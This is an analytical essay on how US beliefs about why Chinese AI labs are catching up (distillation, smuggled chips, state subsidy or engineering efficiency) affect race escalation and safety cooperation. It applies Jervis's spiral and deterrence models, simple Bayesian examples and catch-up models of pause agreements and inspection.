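# How beliefs about why a rival is catching up shape AI race escalation

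## The question and the three explanations

When one country leads in a technology and another catches up, people in the leading country look for a reason. They may decide that the rival copied their work, that its government paid for the progress, or that its engineers were good. In artificial intelligence, the United States leads and China is catching up. DW's *US-China AI rivalry heats up as Chinese models gain ground* (2026) reports that China went from as much as five years behind to a few months behind. In July 2026 the Beijing company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a large language model (an AI system that answers questions and writes text and code). It came close enough to the best American models that Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) declared the American "commanding lead" gone.

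Observers explain that release in different ways. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, treated it as a problem of copying. Nathan Lambert, a machine learning researcher, wrote in Interconnects' *Kimi K3* that copying contributed relatively little at most, and that Chinese companies are extremely good at building models. Others point to the Chinese state. Lin (2026), in *Forged in a Knife Fight*, notes that Beijing's plan to become a world leader in AI by 2030 comes up in practically every congressional briefing on the subject. The question is whether the explanation a leading country believes changes its willingness to escalate the race or to cooperate with its rival on safety.

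### What each explanation covers, and how they mix

The theft explanation is the belief that a rival advances mainly by taking others' work, through spying, smuggling or unauthorised copying. In AI, this copying is mostly distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs so that it gains some of the other's abilities. *DeepSeek, Distillation, and AI IP Theft*, an explainer by the American advocacy group ARI, calls the model that supplies the outputs the "teacher" and the one that learns from them the "student". A developer who has the teacher's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) can tune the student's inner workings to match the teacher's. A developer without them can still send the teacher many questions through its paid interface and train the student on the questions and answers. A Chinese company distilling a closed American model would have to use this second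 method.

Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones that cost less to run. *What is AI distillation?* (Kobie, 2026) reports that even the US security agencies that accused Chinese companies in September 2026 of distilling American models on an industrial scale called the technique legitimate and useful in research. The accusation therefore depends on whose model served as the teacher and whether its owner agreed. Moonshot denies having used American models to train Kimi K3 (Egypt Independent, 2026), and Beijing calls such claims "groundless" (Fortune, 2026).

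Theft can also mean smuggled hardware. Companies train large models on thousands of specialised chips, and the American firm Nvidia designs the leading ones. Since October 2022, US export controls have limited sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* (2025), from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a loophole in the first version of the chip rules. Those rules restricted only chips that exceeded thresholds for both processing power and the speed of data exchange with other chips. Nvidia slowed the data exchange by blowing tiny fuses in finished chips, left their processing power unchanged, and legally sold them to China for a year, until Washington closed the loophole in October 2023. A chip of that type in a Chinese data centre may therefore have been bought legally or smuggled,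 depending on when it was sold.

Smuggling certainly happens, but its scale is hard to measure. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, the newsletter of the research group Epoch AI, compares Chinese and Malaysian customs records. From April 2024 to June 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of servers arriving from Malaysia, at prices typical of AI servers, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of diverted chips, but it does not prove diversion.

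The subsidy explanation is the belief that a rival advances mainly because its government pays for or protects its industry. It seems to appear more in accounts of China's AI industry as a whole than in disputes over any one model. CSIS offers some support for it, citing Gerard DiPippo of the research organisation RAND, who expects China's central and local governments to keep supporting high-tech industries and their rising firms. But Lin's title contrasts the famous state plan with a "knife fight" among Chinese companies, and some of the money is clearly private. Z.ai, another leading Chinese developer, listed in Hong Kong in January 2026 at a value of $7 billion, and by mid-July investors valued it at $65 billion. Those figures come from an assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 model by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026).

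The efficiency explanation is the belief that a rival advances mainly through its own skill, ideas and good use of resources. In *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US*, Osmonbekov (2026) cites analysts who think distillation is "not the only explanation" and point to efficient use of scarce computing power. Similarly, Bloomberg Intelligence analysts say in *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) that American labs push performance with plentiful Nvidia chips, while Chinese firms take a leaner approach.

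Low cost is weaker evidence for efficiency than it looks. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, cost less to run than a comparable American model on five of seven tests, with results ranging from 53 per cent cheaper to 41 per cent more expensive. These figures reflect what users pay at the developer's listed prices. A developer could also charge little because it saved on research by distilling or because its backers covered some of its costs. Low revenue also has several possible explanations. Stewart reports that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much as OpenAI and Anthropic, the two big American developers, combined. A firm could get this close on so little income by copying, drawing on state money, using its resources well, or persuading private investors to wait.

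In practice the three explanations often overlap within one model. A person could fairly cite Kimi K3, for example, for any of them. American companies suspected distillation, but Michiel Bakker, a researcher at MIT and Google DeepMind quoted by The Decoder, thought the results "seem impossible to explain through distillation alone". Its developer, Moonshot, had not disclosed the hardware it trained on, but is a partner of the Chinese technology company Huawei. According to CSIS, Huawei's founder told Xi Jinping in 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards a Chinese chip supply that would be over 70 per cent self-sufficient by 2028. CSIS drew a similar lesson from DeepSeek's breakthrough release in January 2025, warning policymakers against treating it as merely theft and propaganda.

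Because each definition includes the word "mainly", Lambert can grant that Moonshot distilled a little and still hold the efficiency explanation. The explanations differ in which cause they treat as the largest, and two careful people could judge that differently from the same facts.

### How far behind the Chinese models are

The size of the gap is also in dispute, partly because there are several ways to measure it. Most measurements compare open-weight models with closed ones. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) defines an open-weight model as one whose trained weights anyone may download and run. Strictly, an open-source model's developer also publishes the training data and code. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer's service. The strongest American models are closed, while Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.ai release their weights.

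They have commercial reasons for doing so. Moonshot had to stop taking new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3, because demand exceeded its computing capacity, and Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* explains how opening a model lets a developer benefit from other companies' computers. Open release also creates a safety risk, because anyone can strip the safeguards from a downloaded model and, as the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out, nobody can undo a release. The gap between closed and open models gives defenders time to prepare before abilities that exist only behind a company's safeguards become available without them, so it measures a safety margin as well as a national lead.

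The simplest way to count those months is to take an open-weight model's test score and find the first day on which a public closed model had matched it. Raschka (2026) did this on 3 December 2026 in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the leading open-weight model, scored 337 on an index that combines many tests, against 368 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. An earlier Claude had reached Kimi's level 93 days earlier. The lag was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and on this measure it grows by a day every day between releases. The best American open-weight model, from Amazon, was 177 days behind. Raschka adds that labs may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the true American lead longer.

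Harder or less familiar tests show a wider gap. CAISI estimated in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the American frontier, but the model looked only about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report. CAISI's method comes from the design of school exams. It assigns each model i an ability θᵢ and each task j a difficulty δⱼ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability σ(θᵢ − δⱼ), where σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. Fitting these values to the results of 35 models on 16 sets of tests puts all the models on one scale, and the lag is the time since American models had the ability that the Chinese model has now.

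The measured gap depends a good deal on the choice of tests. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96. On a programming test that CAISI had kept private, they scored 44 and 78. CAISI is a US agency, but it fixed its list of tests before seeing the results, which makes it less likely that it chose them to flatter American models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found the same pattern, with open models trailing by roughly eight to ten months on private tests and four to six on public ones.

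The gap is also wide in hacking skill. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that Kimi K3, attacking a simulated company network, reached step 17 of 32 on average, while the strongest American models reached step 28.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put the best open-weight model's lag at 6-7 months in October.

Some reports give the gap as a percentage: Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 6 per cent in June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), in the state newspaper China Daily, at about 3 per cent by October. These percentages are differences in test scores, and a small difference can go with a lag of many months, as the science questions show. A fair reading for late 2026 is a lag of about three months on broad public tests and roughly six to ten on private or specialised ones. Whether the lag will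 grow or shrink is less certain. *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) suggests that it could grow to as much as nine months under export controls and a crackdown on distillation. Anyone who expects that already believes that access to American chips and models accounts for a good part of the Chinese advance.

### Escalation and safety cooperation

Escalation here means denial, own effort, punishment, or dropping safety limits to stay ahead. Denial slows the rival, for instance through export controls, sanctions or closing off access to American models. Own effort speeds up one's own side, through measures such as research spending or lighter regulation. Punishment penalizes the rival for something it has done, for example with a tariff or a criminal charge, whether or not this slows it down. A government or company drops safety limits when it gives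 up a precaution against harm, such as testing a model before release, to save time.

One policy can belong under two of these headings. Sanctions may both punish and deny. Lighter regulation counts as own effort when it speeds up permits for power plants, and as a dropped safety limit when it loosens a rule meant to stop the release of a dangerous model.

The same explanation can lead to several kinds of response, even though theft most obviously suggests punishment and denial, subsidy suggests counter-subsidy, and efficiency suggests harder work at home. ARI's explainer starts from the possibility of theft and recommends denial, through controls on chip exports and remote access, along with checks on who is buying access to American models. But it also recommends building data centres and energy supply faster, which is a form of harder work at home and would make as much sense against a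 rival who had copied nothing.

Safety cooperation means joint steps to reduce shared dangers from AI, such as incident hotlines, common testing or agreed limits. Britain and the United States assessed Kimi K3 together, but they are allies and were testing a rival's model. The cooperation discussed here would include China, which shares the danger the testers found. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the tests, it completed the whole simulated attack in one of ten attempts, and criminals anywhere can download it.

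More escalation does not necessarily mean less cooperation. A government can tighten its chip controls and open a hotline in the same week. If a study finds that people who blame theft want more sanctions, researchers still have to ask them separately about the hotline.

### What is true, what people believe, and what the belief does

Three questions are easy to confuse: which explanation is true, which one people believe, and what that belief causes. The first depends on training data, chips and engineering, and people who study AI companies are best placed to answer it. Polls and officials' public statements can help answer the second. Answering either of these does not answer the third. A mistaken belief in theft could lead to sanctions just as a correct one could. Lambert thinks that observers who followed the "distillation panic" drew the wrong conclusion about how Chinese labs make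 good models. If he is right, policy may be responding to a belief that is partly false.

The effect of these explanations on policy is hard to establish because people do not adopt them at random. Someone who already distrusts China may find the theft explanation more plausible and also want tougher policy, without either view causing the other. An official who wants export controls for other reasons has a motive to talk about theft. In both cases, the belief and the policy appear together, but changing the belief would do little to change the policy.

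A survey experiment could separate these possibilities. Researchers would randomly assign people to groups that all read about the same Chinese model, the same number of months behind. One group would read that the company was catching up by copying, another that it was doing so with state money, and another that its engineers had found better methods. Everyone would then answer the same questions about chip bans, research spending, tariffs, safety testing and a hotline with Beijing. Because the groups were random, differences in their answers would come from the explanation. But the experiment would show only what members of the public say in a survey, which is different from what a president or a company does under pressure.

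Most of the evidence is less direct than that. Theorists of international conflict work out what should follow from a belief about a rival's motives, but they don't test whether it does. Experimenters have changed people's beliefs about why a country lost or gained something, but often in matters such as trade, where nobody is weighing a shared danger. Polls measure what people think of China and of AI, usually without varying their reasons for thinking it. Historical studies cover decisions by real leaders, but only in a handful of cases, and those leaders usually had more than one explanation to consider at once.

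## What an explanation says about a rival's aims: the spiral and deterrence models

An explanation of a rival's progress can change policy by changing what leaders think the rival wants. An American official who believes a Chinese company copied an American model may see the copying as a sign that China means to dominate, and distrust whatever Beijing proposes next. If the official instead believes the company had good engineers, the new model is no particular reason for distrust. Political scientists worked out much of the reasoning behind such judgements during the Cold War, when Western governments could not agree on whether the Soviet Union was ambitious or afraid.

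### Ambitious rivals and frightened ones

Robert Jervis, a political scientist at Columbia University, set out two models of conflict in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976). In the deterrence model, conflict comes from an aggressive rival that reads restraint as weakness, so firmness helps. An aggressive government makes a demand, and its neighbours, who want peace and underestimate its hostility, offer a compromise. The aggressor concludes that threats work and demands more, and when the neighbours finally warn that they will fight, it does not believe them. In *War and Misperception* (1988), Jervis also calls this the World War II model, though he thinks Hitler would have gone to war even without such a misunderstanding.

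In the spiral model, conflict grows from mutual fear, so threats provoke and reassurance helps. Government A buys weapons because it feels unsafe. Government B cannot tell whether the weapons are for defence, so it buys some too. A knows that it meant no harm and assumes that B knows this as well, so it sees B's weapons as an unprovoked threat and buys more. According to Jervis in *Deterrence and Perception*, leaders generally do assume that their own intentions are clear, especially when they do not want to expand.

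Spirals often start from the security dilemma, in which one state's defensive steps make another feel less safe and prompt it to respond. John Herz coined the term in 1950 (*Does Anyone Still Understand the 'Security Dilemma'?*, Foreign Policy). Jervis, in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, traces the problem to the lack of any sovereign above states, which makes it hard for even contented states to get what they want. Wright (2021), in *Tribalism Among Nations*, quotes his line that states trying to defend themselves "get too much and too little". They get too much because their forces could also be used to attack, and too little because their neighbours arm in response.

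A spiral can happen without anyone making a mistake. A government may know that its weapons frighten others and see no other way to be safe. Van Evera's *Three Types of Spirals* separates this tragic case from spirals that begin with an error. Leaders may wrongly expect threats to make others comply, or may not notice that they have threatened anyone, as when American forces approached the Yalu river, on the Chinese border, in 1950. Van Evera prefers to keep the name "spiral model" for conflicts driven by error.

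Leaders who hold one model will do roughly the opposite of leaders who hold the other. *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of MIT OpenCourseWare course notes, describes what each model advises and the harm it can do, roughly as follows.

| | Deterrence model | Spiral model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The rival | Wants more than it admits | Is angry or afraid |
| Advice | Threaten punishment and do not yield | Conciliate and avoid threats |
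| Harm if the rival is the other kind | A frightened rival grows more hostile, and its hostility seems to justify further threats | An aggressive rival takes concessions as weakness, demands more and ignores later warnings |

Firmness isn't necessarily the safer mistake for someone who doesn't know which kind of rival they face, because an arms build-up could frighten a peaceful rival into becoming a dangerous one. Jervis (1988) cites an argument that leaves out this risk, made by Richard Perle, a former American assistant secretary of defense. Perle argued that the United States should build up its arms whenever it doubted Soviet intentions, because the arms would be needed if the Soviets were aggressive and would only waste some money if they were not. An official who thinks that chip controls would cost only some lost sales if China turned out to be harmless leaves out the same risk.

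Jervis therefore thinks that people who argue over the two models mostly disagree about a particular state's intentions. Watching the conflict unfold may not settle the disagreement either. The United States and Japan exchanged increasingly harsh threats and measures through the 1930s, which looks like a spiral, but Jervis thinks their aims were incompatible from the start and the exchange only revealed this. The conflict over chips is similarly hard to interpret. Washington restricted sales from 2022, and Chinese companies have since worked to build their own supply. Fear of being cut off could explain that effort, but so could Beijing's goal of leading the world in AI by 2030, which it set before the controls began.

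### Greedy states and insecure states

A state may seize a neighbour's land because it covets the land or because it feels unsafe without it. Words like "aggressive" and "expansionist" don't distinguish between these motives. In *Political Consequences of Military Strategy* (1992), the political scientist Charles Glaser separates them by calling a state greedy if it wants to expand for reasons other than its own security. Greedy and non-greedy states may each feel secure or insecure, so there are four possible types.

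The deterrence model describes a greedy state that feels secure, and the spiral model describes an insecure state that is not greedy. Glaser's main criticism of Jervis is that he left out states that are both greedy and insecure. Such states are harder for leaders to deal with because the threats that restrain their ambition also add to their fear. Both traits also come in degrees, so asking whether a state is greedy or insecure is a simplification, even when it is useful.

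In an AI race, a greedy government would want the lead in order to dominate others, even if nobody threatened it. An insecure government would want to catch up because it feared what the leader might do with the lead. Both would work hard to catch up, so evidence that Beijing badly wants to lead in AI does not by itself show that it is greedy. Glaser makes a similar point about 1914. Evidence that Germany wanted war does not discredit the spiral model, he argues, unless Germany wanted it for some reason other than insecurity.

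Liff and Ikenberry, in *Racing toward Tragedy?* (2014), tried to tell these motives apart in the military competition between China, the United States and their neighbours. They found some evidence of a security dilemma, but in several cases the competition came wholly or partly from a conflict of interests, in which at least one side thought the other wanted to change the existing order. Their evidence concerns ships, budgets and disputed islands and is more than ten years old, so it cannot settle what China wants from AI, but it suggests that China is unlikely to be driven purely by greed or purely by fear. They also argue that government rhetoric can contribute to a spiral. If so, a public accusation of theft could do harm even if no sanction followed.

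Policy depends heavily on whether a rival is judged to be greedy or insecure. In *Fear Factor*, Glaser (2024) gives the standard advice for dealing with China and Russia if they are greedy, which is to strengthen America's military advantages, show resolve and use economic and political policies to weaken them. That amounts to a case for denial. If they are insecure, the same steps may make matters worse, and Washington has to weigh the security dilemma.

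Even a greedy rival might be worth cooperating with on safety. Glaser lists five assumptions that the deterrence model makes but deterrence theory in general does not need. One is that the two sides have few interests in common, which seems doubtful for AI. Even a government that wants to dominate its neighbours does not want criminals to use a downloaded model against its own banks and hospitals. Under the deterrence model, the rival would also read any American offer as weakness, but offering an incident hotline gives away very little. The MIT course notes warn most strongly against concessions that add to a rival's power to take more, a description that fits advanced chips fairly well but not a hotline.

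### What theft shows about aims

Jervis thought that people debating policy should ask which of the rival's actions would count as evidence against their own view, according to Domsalla's *Perception and Misperception in International Politics Precis*, a digest of the 1976 book. This suggests a way to test each explanation. An act is evidence of greed only if greedy states do it more often than insecure ones, and the strength of the evidence depends on how much more often.

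Suppose an official sets aside the mixed types and starts out thinking that the rival is as likely to be greedy as insecure. Suppose also that greedy states in the rival's position steal technology 90 per cent of the time and insecure states 70 per cent of the time. Out of 100 such rivals, 45 of the 50 greedy states and 35 of the 50 insecure ones steal. Greedy states are therefore 45 of the 80 that steal, or 56 per cent. Learning of the theft should raise the official's estimate that the rival is greedy from 50 per cent to 56, which is hardly a reason to change policy.

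Now suppose that insecure states steal only 30 per cent of the time. There are still 45 greedy thieves but only 15 insecure ones, so the probability that a thief is greedy rises to 75 per cent. In general, if the starting probability of greed is p, and greedy and insecure states steal at rates a and b, the probability after a theft is pa / (pa + (1 − p)b). Greedy states steal at the same rate in both examples, so the difference comes entirely from how often insecure states steal, which is easy to overlook when judging a thief.

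The starting point matters as well, as the same formula shows for more and less suspicious officials.

| Probability of greed before the theft | After it, if insecure states steal 70% of the time | After it, if insecure states steal 30% of the time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 24% | 43% |
| 50% | 56% | 75% |
| 80% | 84% | 92% |

An official who starts at 20 per cent and treats the theft as strong evidence still ends up less suspicious than one who starts at 50 per cent and hasn't heard about it. Two officials could therefore agree that a Chinese company committed the theft and on how much this shows, but still disagree about how suspicious to be of China.

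Nobody has measured these rates for AI, and the numbers are only illustrative. There is some reason to think the rate is high for insecure states. Copying saves money whatever a country's aims are, and a country that the leader has cut off from chips and models has an extra motive to smuggle and copy, which grows with its fear of falling behind. But a government that mainly wanted to be left alone might restrain its companies from large-scale copying because it would expect the leader to retaliate. The kind of theft probably matters too. We learn more about a government's aims when its spies steal plans for a weapon with no defensive use than when a start-up sends a competitor's chatbot a million questions.

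It also matters who decided to steal. The formula treats the rival as a single actor, but in AI the alleged copiers are companies that compete fiercely with one another. According to Domsalla's digest, Jervis warned that people tend to see others' behaviour as more centralised and planned than it is. If a company distils an American model to save money, without orders from Beijing, it would probably have done so whether the government was greedy or insecure. The theft is then weak evidence about the government's aims, though if the government knows of the copying and protects the copiers, that is its own decision.

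Subsidy is weak evidence for a similar reason. A greedy government would pay for chips and AI because it wanted to dominate, and an insecure one would pay because it feared losing access to foreign suppliers. Governments with neither motive also support industries they think will create jobs. If nearly every type of state would subsidise, learning of the subsidy should leave the official's estimate close to 50 per cent. The details of a subsidy could be stronger evidence. Money for a domestic chip supply fits fear and ambition about equally well, but a programme to sell abroad at a loss until foreign competitors went out of business would fit ambition rather better.

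Good engineers work under all kinds of governments, so an official who learns that Moonshot trained its model with unusual efficiency learns almost nothing about what Beijing would do with a lead. The estimate should stay near 50 per cent, and should not rise merely because the official feels less certain than before. Jervis observed that states unable to read each other's motives tend to assume the worst. Glaser's *The Security Dilemma Revisited* (1997) calls that a logical error, because an estimate should not change without new information.

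The efficiency explanation could be reassuring in one way. If theft is evidence of greed, the absence of theft must be evidence against it. In the first example, 90 per cent of greedy states steal and 70 per cent of insecure ones do. Of the 100 rivals, 5 greedy and 15 insecure ones do not steal, so a rival known to have stolen nothing is only 25 per cent likely to be greedy. When theft is common, its absence is much better evidence of a rival's aims than theft is. In practice this rarely helps, because nobody can easily prove that a company copied nothing, and the efficiency explanation allows for some copying.

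So of the three explanations, only theft should change an official's estimate of the rival's greed by much, and only if frightened states rarely steal.

### Why observers see character in unwelcome acts

People may not reason this way. In particular, they tend to put others' unwelcome behaviour down to bad character and others' welcome behaviour down to circumstances, and to do the reverse for themselves. This tendency would lead them to read too much into theft. *Reputation as a Means of Deterrence and Compellence*, from Japan's defence research institute, NIDS, explains how this psychology underlies the political scientist Jonathan Mercer's argument that a country's reputation is not worth fighting for. Mercer made that argument in *Reputation and international politics* (1996), where he also drew on a series of crises before the First World War.

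Mercer wrote about reputations for resolve, meaning the willingness to fight. If he is right, an adversary that stands firm seems resolute by nature, while one that backs down seems to have had no choice, so it never looks weak. If the same is true of AI, American officials would probably see Chinese copying as a sign of China's character and attribute a Chinese offer of joint testing to temporary pressure.

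In the worked example, this bias makes an observer attribute theft to character and overlook the circumstances that might lead an insecure state to steal. The observer in effect assumes that insecure states steal 30 per cent of the time when the true figure is 70, and so raises the estimate from 50 per cent to 75 when the evidence justifies only 56. If the same observer also explains away cooperative acts, the estimate can rise but will rarely fall.

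Jervis (1988) gives examples of the pattern. American leaders thought China had no reason to fear the troops approaching the Yalu, so they attributed its entry into the Korean War to unremitting hostility. India understood how the Chinese felt in that case, but when China attacked India in 1962, India saw no provocation and concluded that future cooperation was impossible. Victims of an act seem to find it especially hard to see the circumstances that led to it, and American companies whose models have been copied are in that position.

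Trying harder to imagine the other side's fears may not help much. Landau-Wells (2024), in *Effort versus accuracy*, found that Americans who did not share a worry about climate change or illegal immigration were no better than chance at guessing the reasons behind it.

Mercer's conclusions have not held up in full. Daryl Press also thought that reputation matters little, but because leaders judge a threat by the other state's present power and interests. Dale Copeland pointed out that the psychology depends on whom the observer counts as "other", since an ally may be part of "us". Alex Weisiger and Keren Yarhi-Milo later found, across many disputes, that states which had taken a hard line in past crises were less likely to face challenges in the following years. NIDS, which reviews all of this work, says that most scholars now think reputation can matter a good deal. The work suggests that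 past behaviour is sometimes informative, so an observer who blames character is not always wrong, though it does not disprove the tendency to do so. In the 1930s, for example, the British official Robert Vansittart judged Hitler far better than many of his colleagues did, with no more evidence than they had.

The tendency could also help explain why people who already distrust China find theft plausible, since they can then blame China's unwelcome progress on its character. Their belief in theft would then seem to justify the distrust that produced it. Nobody can tell from theory how strong this effect is, which is one reason to run experiments on how Americans and Chinese interpret each other's behavior.

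### Would a thief keep an agreement?

The better argument for worrying about a rival's theft is that it is evidence of dishonesty, whether or not it is evidence of greed. A state that smuggles chips, copies models without permission and then denies it has shown that it will secretly break rules when it gains by doing so. Under an agreement to limit dangerous AI training, it would have to give up something valuable, and others would have to take its word that it had done so. Its motives hardly matter, because a state that steals out of fear of falling behind would have the same reason to cheat on a limit, and practice in hiding what it does.

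On the deterrence model, credibility on one issue carries over to others, so if a leader lets theft go unpunished, its rival may expect little punishment for breaking an agreement. Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's results give this idea some support, since they suggest that states draw lessons from one crisis for the next.

In *Deterrence and Perception*, Jervis thought that others would probably expect a state that had backed down once to do so again in a similar situation, but that nobody could say much about very different situations. He was writing about resolve, and honesty may carry over between situations more or less easily than resolve does. Still, distilling a competitor's model is quite different from breaking a treaty. A company can copy without its government's approval, and the government may not think copying wrong. If the government signs a limit and then breaks it, it has broken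 its own promise, and other governments will take note.

The main reply is that a verified agreement doesn't rest on trust. Jervis describes deterrence as convincing someone that the punishment they can expect outweighs what they would gain, and the same comparison applies to cheating. Let G be the gain from cheating undetected, L the loss from being caught, and d the chance that inspectors catch it. Cheating is worthwhile only if (1 − d)G is larger than dL, or equivalently if d is smaller than G / (G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 30, inspectors need to catch just over a quarter of violations to make cheating not worthwhile. If a greedier state values the same gain at 30, they need to catch just over half. So believing that the rival is greedy is a reason to demand better inspection, and a reason to refuse an agreement only if good enough inspection is impossible.

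A rival may have reason to cheat on some AI agreements. Inspectors would find it much harder to spot a secret training run than a missile silo, and when the follower is only months behind, finding a violation a year later is not much better than never finding it. The penalty for cheating is also a problem, because part of it is losing access to things such as American chips. If Washington has already cut off that access to punish theft, it has less left to threaten, which could make the rival more likely to break the agreement, whatever its character.

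Jervis (1988) recommended policies that do not fail disastrously if the leader has misjudged the rival. He wanted leaders to combine firmness with reassurance, but admitted that neither governments nor scholars had really worked out how. An agreement with good inspection comes close to doing both, because it reassures a frightened rival and catches a greedy one. Safety agreements differ in how much inspection they need. A hotline needs almost none, since neither side gains much by refusing to answer. A promise to test open-weight models before release is fairly easy to check, because anyone can download the model and repeat the tests. A limit on what companies train in private is hard to check.

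Someone who believes a rival is catching up through theft and worries about cheating should object most to limits that can't be verified, less to common testing, and hardly at all to a hotline. If people who blame theft oppose all three about equally, fear of cheating is probably not their main reason.

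## What an explanation says about a rival's speed

An explanation of how a rival caught up implies a forecast of its future progress. An American official who thinks a Chinese company advances by copying American models should expect it to slow down when there is less to copy. An official who credits the company's own engineers should expect it to keep advancing even if American companies stop. These forecasts matter whatever Beijing's motives are, because they bear on whether the leader can slow down for safety without losing its lead.

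### A copying rival and a self-reliant one

A small example with invented numbers shows the difference. Suppose AI ability is measured in units and the leader gains *g* units per month. The follower gains *a* units per month from its own work and also copies a share *c* of the gap each month, since a wider gap leaves more to copy. The gap changes by *g* − *a* − *c* × gap each month. If *g* is larger than *a*, the gap settles at (*g* − *a*)/*c*.

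Let g be 10, a be 4 and c be 0.5. The gap settles at 12 units, or 1.2 months of the leader's progress. At that distance the follower copies 6 units a month and develops 4 of its own, which matches the leader's 10. The follower is a much weaker developer, but anyone watching only the test scores would see both companies improving at the same speed.

Suppose instead the follower is just as far behind but gains 9 units a month by its own work and copies nothing. The same policies affect it very differently.

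| What the leader does | Copying follower (a = 4, c = 0.5) | Self-reliant follower (a = 9, c = 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps gaining 10 units a month | Gap stays at 12 | Gap grows by 1 a month |
| Halves the leaks | Gap widens to 24 | No effect |
| Denies chips, cutting a by 1 | Gap widens to 14 | Gap grows by 2 a month |
| Speeds up to 12 a month | Gap widens to 16, and the follower speeds up to 12 | Gap grows by 3 a month |
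| Slows to 6 a month | Gap narrows to 4, and the follower slows to 6 | Gap shrinks by 3 a month, and the follower takes the lead after 4 months |
| Stops | Follower catches up in 1.8 months | Follower catches up in 1.3 months |

Against the copying follower, the leader can slow to any speed above 4 and never lose the lead. A leader that blames theft has reason to close off access to its models, but also to think that slowing down for safety would do little harm to its position. Speeding up extends the lead less than it seems to, because a faster leader gives the copier more to copy. In the example, a 20% faster leader extends its lead only from 1.2 months to 1.3. If the theft explanation is right, the faster data-centre building that ARI recommends would mostly speed up both sides.

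Some theft works differently. A smuggled chip runs the follower's own experiments, so it adds to a, and it would keep adding if the leader stopped. If spies steal a model's weights, they close the whole gap at once. Some copying is also legal. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, points out that openly released models and training techniques help other countries catch up. The theft explanation gives a clear forecast only when the person who believes it says what the rival takes.

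A subsidy is part of *a*, but governments control it. Suppose state money accounts for 3 of the self-reliant follower's 9 units. The leader's government could match it and raise *g* to 13. Both sides would then race faster, and faster still if the follower's government responded. The two governments could instead bargain. If the follower's government withdrew its 3 units and the leader's government held its companies to 7, the lead would still grow by 1 unit a month, and both countries would have more time for safety work at each level of ability. Governments would find it harder to bargain over how clever their engineers are, but they might still agree on what the engineers work on. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager describe a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. People who think the follower is catching up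 through theft will probably see such a pact as rewarding the thief.

### How long a halted leader stays ahead

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) builds a fuller model on the same two terms, the follower's own research and a share of the gap. Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, calls the second term diffusion, which covers any knowledge that passes from the leader to the follower. In this model, the follower's own research speeds up as the follower gets more computing power and as its AI models help with the work.

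If the leader halts and the follower's own research continues at a constant speed, the follower catches up after ln(1 + u)/c months, where u is the ratio of copying to own research at the moment of the halt. In the invented example u is 6/4, which gives the 1.8 months in the table. This is longer than the original lag of 1.2 months because copying contributes less as the gap closes, so the follower's progress slows toward the speed of its own research.

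Gan takes two figures from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group: the follower trails by six months, and it would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped. Both can hold only if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start. That share is derived from assumed figures, and nobody has measured it. A follower that kept the same six-month lag through its own research alone would catch a stopped leader in 6.0 months, and one with the same computing power as the leader would do so in 4.4. If Lambert is right that copying contributed little to the best Chinese models, an American pause would be safe for about half as long as the AI Futures Project expects, unless legal learning from American work makes up the difference.

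The mix of own research and diffusion also determines which kind of denial works. In Gan's model, halving the diffusion rate, which stands for better protection of research secrets, lengthens the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Cutting the follower's own speed by a quarter, which stands for chip controls, lengthens it to 13.5. The cuts differ in size, and Gan does not estimate what either would cost. For small cuts, at least when the follower's own speed is constant, a 1 per cent cut in own research adds 1 per cent of the original lag to the catch-up time, and a 1 per cent cut in diffusion adds 1 per cent of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. When the follower copies nothing, the catch-up time equals the lag, so protecting secrets gains the leader nothing.

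### Less able but less trustworthy

If a rival seems to be catching up through theft, it looks less able, because it depends on the leader, and less trustworthy, for the reasons given in the discussion of its aims. An official deciding whether to sign a safety agreement has to weigh these two impressions against each other.

Gan considers two countries that agree to pause but could each secretly carry on. The inspection needed to deter cheating is proportional to the temptation to cheat, and inversely proportional to the time the other side has to respond before the cheat overtakes it. A copying rival that takes 12 months to catch up would therefore need no more inspection than a self-reliant one that takes six, even if it were twice as tempted by Gan's measure.

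How long the agreement can last also depends on how much of the rival's progress comes from diffusion. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a follower that cheats later catches up sooner. It takes 8.6 months if it cheats after one year and 5.7 if it cheats after two. With the payoffs Gan chose, inspection is worthwhile for both countries until month 18.9 if diffusion supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. At 41 per cent the limit falls to month 2.5, and if diffusion supplies nothing the agreement never starts. These dates depend on invented payoffs, but a shorter catch-up time would make cheating harder to deter whatever the payoffs were.

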